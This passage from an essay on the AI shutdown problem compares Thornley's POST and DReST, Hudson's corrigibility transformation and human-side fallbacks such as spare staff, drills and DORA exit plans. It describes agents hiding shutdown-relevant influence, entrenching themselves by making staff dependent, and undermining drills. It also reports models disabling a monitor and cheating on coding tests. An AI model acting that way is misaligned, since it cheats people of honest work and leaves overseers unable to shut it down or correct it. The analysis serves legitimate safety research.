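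A pledge works in a similar way. Suppose a company promises to withdraw support worth 2 points from any agent it catches influencing its own shutdown, and it catches one in a hundred. The expected loss is 0.02 points, which is enough to deter influence that does nothing for the agent's task. Hiding that influence would also take some effort, so the agent still does better by leaving shutdown alone. But if the influence improves the agent's speech by a point, the agent does better by accepting the expected loss, or by hiding the influence if that takes less than 0.02 points' worth of effort. The pledge can therefore lead an agent to hide entrenchment that is a by-product of doing its task well.

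### Finding the act to penalise

Trainers can only mark down an act if they can recognise it. A version of this problem came up in the comments on *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley's 2024 forum post. Thornley said that he wanted agents to satisfy Timestep Dominance by their own beliefs. He guessed that the objection was that trainers who don't know what an agent believes can't tell which of its choices to mark down. He was fairly optimistic that trainers could work this out. That seems reasonable when an agent spends money on guarding its off switch, but less so when the act is the agent's choice of words, because the trainers may not know what effect the words have.

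By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 6,300 users for each wording to detect a sentence that lowers the chance of shutdown from 50 to 47.5 per cent. It would need about 630,000 for each wording to detect a sentence with a tenth of that effect.

Trainers could instead measure the total effect of a model's habits. After 100 such choices, the difference is between a 50 per cent chance of shutdown and one below 1 per cent, which would show up with a couple of dozen users. But people also become reluctant to switch off a model because it works well. Penalising the model for users' reluctance would punish it for writing better speeches, unless trainers first separated out the reluctance caused by manipulation.

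A missing manual is a different problem, because the model took no action that anyone could label. To penalise the omission, trainers need a standard for what the manual should contain, and once they have one, it is simpler to reward the model for writing a manual that meets it.

### Rewarding an agent for being replaceable

Trainers could teach the agent to care, among other things, about being easy to replace when it compares lives of the same length. Writing handover files and documentation would then raise its payoff for a given lifespan instead of lowering it.

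The reward has to depend on something people can measure. Rewarding page count would produce long files. A better test would be to have a stand-in write a speech once a month using only the file. The subject should be one the model couldn't have predicted, since otherwise the model might just leave finished speeches in the file. The reward should depend on the stand-in's score and not the gap between her score and the model's, because the model could close the gap by writing worse. If the office's speeches scored 6 before the model arrived, a stand-in who still scores 6 is a rough sign that the model meets Carey and Everitt's condition of caution, at least for speeches.

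This remedy works against both kinds of entrenchment if the reward is large enough. Suppose that taking over the mayor's diary improves the speech by 1 point at each length, but lowers the stand-in's score by 2 points because she no longer knows what the mayor has been doing. If each of the stand-in's points is worth 0.6 to the model, it gains 1 point and loses 1.2 by taking the diary, so it turns the diary down. It does better if it takes the diary and copies the entries into the file. If copying lowers the model's total by 0.1 points and restores the stand-in's score, the model comes out 0.9 ahead. The reward therefore lets the model do the extra work as long as it repairs the dependence, whereas a penalty on influence would have discouraged it from taking the diary.

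To some extent, this brings back the problem that POST was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide which abilities people should keep, how good a stand-in needs to be, and how much good work to give up for the stand-in's sake. These are judgements about what people want, but they are much narrower than full alignment, and a city could revise them as it went along.

Thornley's point that only POST has to be right on the first try is weaker for replaceability than for most goals. If an agent has a poor idea of what makes a good speech, its poor speeches don't make it harder to retrain. But an agent with a poor idea of a good handover leaves its office too dependent on it to spare it easily for retraining, so trainers would have to get this goal roughly right early on.

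The agent might also pursue the goal in ways nobody wanted. Carey and Everitt note that an agent meeting their conditions could manipulate people into being vigilant, provided it did enough good to make up for the manipulation. A model whose objective includes the staff's skills could likewise frighten them into practising.

### Retraining an agent that people need

Thornley's remedy for the recklessness of neutral agents is to shut them down and retrain them. He points out that under any scheme short of full alignment, agents will make some choices that people dislike, and that neutral agents at least let people correct them. The table shows how the remedy applies to Work or Steal, his name for the earlier choice between earning $1 honestly and stealing $2.

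| Option | Payoff if early | Payoff if late |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 101 |
| Steal, before retraining | 2 | 102 |
| Steal, after retraining | 0 | 100 |

After retraining, working is better at both lengths, so the agent works. Thornley expects that repeating the process can remove all the bad effects of recklessness.

The same procedure could in principle correct by-product entrenchment. If an office notices that its model has been improving the speeches in a way that makes the staff depend on it, trainers can shut the model down and lower the payoff of that method from 5 and 10 to below 4 and 9. This is the large penalty again, but trainers apply it after seeing the behaviour, so they don't have to predict it.

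But each attempt involves some loss, and that loss can grow. Suppose the office will lose 3 points over the coming year to a fault that retraining would cure. While the old speechwriter is on call, the office loses 1 point by shutting the agent down for retraining, so it goes ahead. Two years later she has left, the office would lose 5 points by shutting the agent down, and it puts up with an identical fault. Nothing about the agent has changed. It would still allow the shutdown, and Thornley's proofs still hold.

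The retraining loop handles dependence on the model worse than almost any other fault. Dependence builds up slowly, people tend to notice it late, and it makes retraining the model more disruptive. Theft, by contrast, usually shows up quickly in a bank account, while the model is still easy to replace. An office could reduce the problem by scheduling the first few rounds of retraining for the early months, whether or not it had found anything wrong, and by looking specifically for work that only the model could do.

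### Changing the training

Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI companies take the training tasks they already planned to use, add clear ways for an agent to affect how long it runs, and then train the agent on them with DReST. The agent might emit a stop signal, ask for more time or spend resources on staying operational. These controls are all explicit. In the cases that matter most here, the agent can affect how long it runs without giving anything up, and it does so in less obvious ways, such as through the wording of an email.

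Trainers could add prompts in which influencing shutdown leaves the work equally good, and reward the model for leaving shutdown alone. This would stop the drift. Rewarding an even split, as DReST does for known lifespans, would teach the model to choose at random between delaying shutdown and leaving it alone, which is what produces the 0.7 per cent figure. If every added prompt offered a way to delay shutdown, the model might learn to prefer early shutdown, so half should offer a way to hasten it instead, again with a reward for leaving it alone.

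This habit is compatible with Neutrality+, which does not specify how to break ties. Llama's reluctance to influence shutdown in the earlier experiments is a hint that a model can acquire such a habit, though Llama was also reluctant when influencing shutdown improved the work. If the habit only broke ties, an advantage of a hundredth of a point would override it, so trainers would do better to aim for a small but definite dislike of influencing shutdown that also covers near-ties.

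Trainers could cover the less obvious cases by building simulated offices where the staff decide each week whether to keep a spare writer. They could run the same conversation thousands of times with one sentence changed, and so measure effects that would take hundreds of thousands of real users to detect. The labels would only be as good as the simulated staff, and real people may grow attached to a model for reasons the simulation leaves out.

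Beneficial cases are harder to add to training. If a model learned to reject every improvement that also kept it running, it would have to reject good writing, because the mayor keeps a model that writes well. Trainers would need to reward a speech that scored 10 because the model drafted it better, but penalize one that scored 10 because the model kept the records where only it could find them. They can do this for examples they think of, but they must judge for each one which kinds of dependence people mind.

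A reader of Thornley's 2025 paper proposed a different reward, aimed directly at Neutrality+. Each trajectory-length would occur a fixed number of times, so the agent could gain only by doing better within each length, not by making one length more likely. For example, the scores could be averaged over 50 short trajectories and 50 long ones for each policy. An agent that left shutdown alone would then earn 6.5. An agent that influenced shutdown would earn 5.5 if doing so came at a loss, 6.5 if it came at no loss, and 7.5 if it brought a benefit.

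That would remove the incentive to give something up for a later shutdown, which DReST only weakened in the language models. When the model could delay shutdown without giving anything up, both options would still score the same, so training wouldn't push it either way and any tendency it already had could survive. It would also reward some advance commitments, such as building the robot in the coin-toss example, because the robot raises the average payoff of a late shutdown.

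### Combining the design with others

If the remaining gaps in POST are free and beneficial influence, another design might cover them. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that lets people change the agent or shut it down. It has four steps:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse any change or shutdown request without losing anything. It then has no reason to spend resources on stopping people from sending one.
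2. Have the agent predict how well each action would serve its original goal if it took that action and refused all requests.
3. Reward the action by that prediction even if the agent accepts requests, and add a small bonus for accepting them.
4. Give the reward as soon as the agent chooses, before it acts, and make the agent care about nothing later.

The agent picks the action that would be best if nobody could stop it, and then lets people stop it. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to resist without making the agent perform worse when nobody asks it to stop.

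The rule applies to the mayor's speech if every early shutdown would come as a request the model could refuse. The model would always reach the late shutdown by refusing, so only the late score counts.

| Option | Score if early | Score if late | Reward, before the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Costly influence | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Free influence | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Beneficial influence | 5 | 10 | 10 |

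The ranking is the same as under Neutrality, including the ties. Hudson acknowledges the tie in a footnote, warning that the goal doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so. People should therefore set up the update channel so that an agent always loses at least a little by disrupting it. This is essentially Thornley's answer to the reader with the persuasive model. Hudson also accepts that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and points to research on conservative agents, which avoid drastic actions.

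Hudson relies on the original goal to meet Carey and Everitt's other conditions by keeping people informed and making sure that shutdown does no harm. That amounts to rewarding replaceability, and it requires the same judgements about what people need.

Hudson criticises Thornley's agents for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. The criticism has some merit, since fixed weights can give a lot of importance to a long life that will almost certainly not happen. But Hudson's transformed goal also assigns each action the value it would have if the agent carried on. In Work or Steal, stealing has a value of 102 and working 101, so Hudson's agent steals too if the only consequence of stealing is a shutdown request.

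An experiment with language models shows the same combination of bad behaviour and acceptance of shutdown. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of runs, but this fell to 1 per cent when the prompt also gave them the transformed goal. They still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. The result is encouraging for a change of prompt alone, but disabling a monitor is an explicit act, unlike letting an office's staff forget how to write speeches.

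Hudson's design would still add to POST because it covers changes to an agent's goals as well as shutdown, so operators could correct a running model without giving it a reason to object. An extended version penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist correction, but it assumes trainers can list the actions that would create them.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority over success at the task, so an agent would not evade the instruction to do better work. The paper's model is a game in which the human sends a message and the robot then acts on it, so the priority applies only once somebody has given the instruction. The speechwriting model makes itself indispensable before that point, so the mayor never gives the instruction.

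An older proposal, called causal indifference, comes closer to what the office needs. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that evaluates its plans as if something outside its control decided whether the shutdown instruction came. The agent doesn't try to influence the instruction, but it does prepare for it. If trainers made a good handover one of the agent's goals in the event of shutdown, it would have a reason to get the file ready in advance. But it would still have no reason to seek or avoid influence over the instruction when gaining that influence didn't set back its other goals. Carey and Everitt add that such an agent has no incentive to keep people properly informed.

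Combining these designs would help if they failed in different cases. Thornley's and Hudson's both fail in cases of free and beneficial influence, because they remove the value of avoiding shutdown but leave the rest of the agent's behavior to depend on its other goals.

### Spare writers, drills and exit plans

Measures on the human side have an advantage over all of these because they don't require knowing why an office would become dependent. Keeping a spare writer helps whether the dependence would have come from a coin toss, from good service or from the office's own decision to save a salary.

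The office may still decide not to pay to keep its old speechwriter available. In the earlier example, keeping a model that had turned bad gave the office a utility of −2, and shutting it down would have given −5. If the office pays the speechwriter a retainer of 0.5, shutdown leaves it at −0.5. The retainer then saves 1.5 if the model turns bad and wastes 0.5 if it doesn't. It is worth paying only if the model has more than a 25 per cent chance of turning bad, and most offices would put the chance lower. This calculation leaves out the residents who would suffer from bad decisions at city hall, which is one argument for making some kind of fallback compulsory.

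A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. The office could switch the model off for a day each month, without warning the staff, and record what work didn't get done. Unlike the tests that Biyani and colleagues ran on the agent, this drill would test its users. A one-day drill will miss annual tasks and skills that fade over several months, so the office would also need an occasional longer one.

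If the office runs a drill by suspending a neutral model's access for a day, the model gets less done in the same time before shutdown, so it has a reason to make drills rare or make them look like failures. As with budget cuts, the office can remove that reason by sending the real shutdown signal and then restarting the model, provided the model has no preference about what happens after the signal.

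Financial firms in the European Union already have a legal duty of this kind. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), firms that use outside technology suppliers for services supporting critical or important functions "shall put in place exit strategies" (Article 28, reproduced in Springlex, 2022). The strategies must allow for the supplier failing, its service getting worse and the firm's business being disrupted (myctrl.tools, *Article 28.8*). They must also cover cases in which the firm ends the contract itself, for example because the arrangement has left the authorities unable to supervise the firm effectively.

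According to *DORA compliance*, from the trade publication FinTech Global, the practical test is whether a firm can end or move a service without interrupting the function that depends on it for longer than that function can tolerate. This is close to asking whether the firm can withstand the shutdown. *DORA compliance* also describes firms falling short because the lawyers finish their part well ahead of schedule while the operations staff are left with a migration timetable that was never realistic. DORA sets no single deadline for completing an exit.

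Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank that rents an AI model for important work would presumably have to plan for losing it. DORA places no such duty on a mayor's office, and its article on suppliers does not clearly cover a model that a bank built itself. The exit plan it requires is also only for leaving a supplier. A bank that plans to switch to another company's model has prepared for the first company's bankruptcy, but not for a fault that both models share, and its staff may be no better able to do the work themselves.
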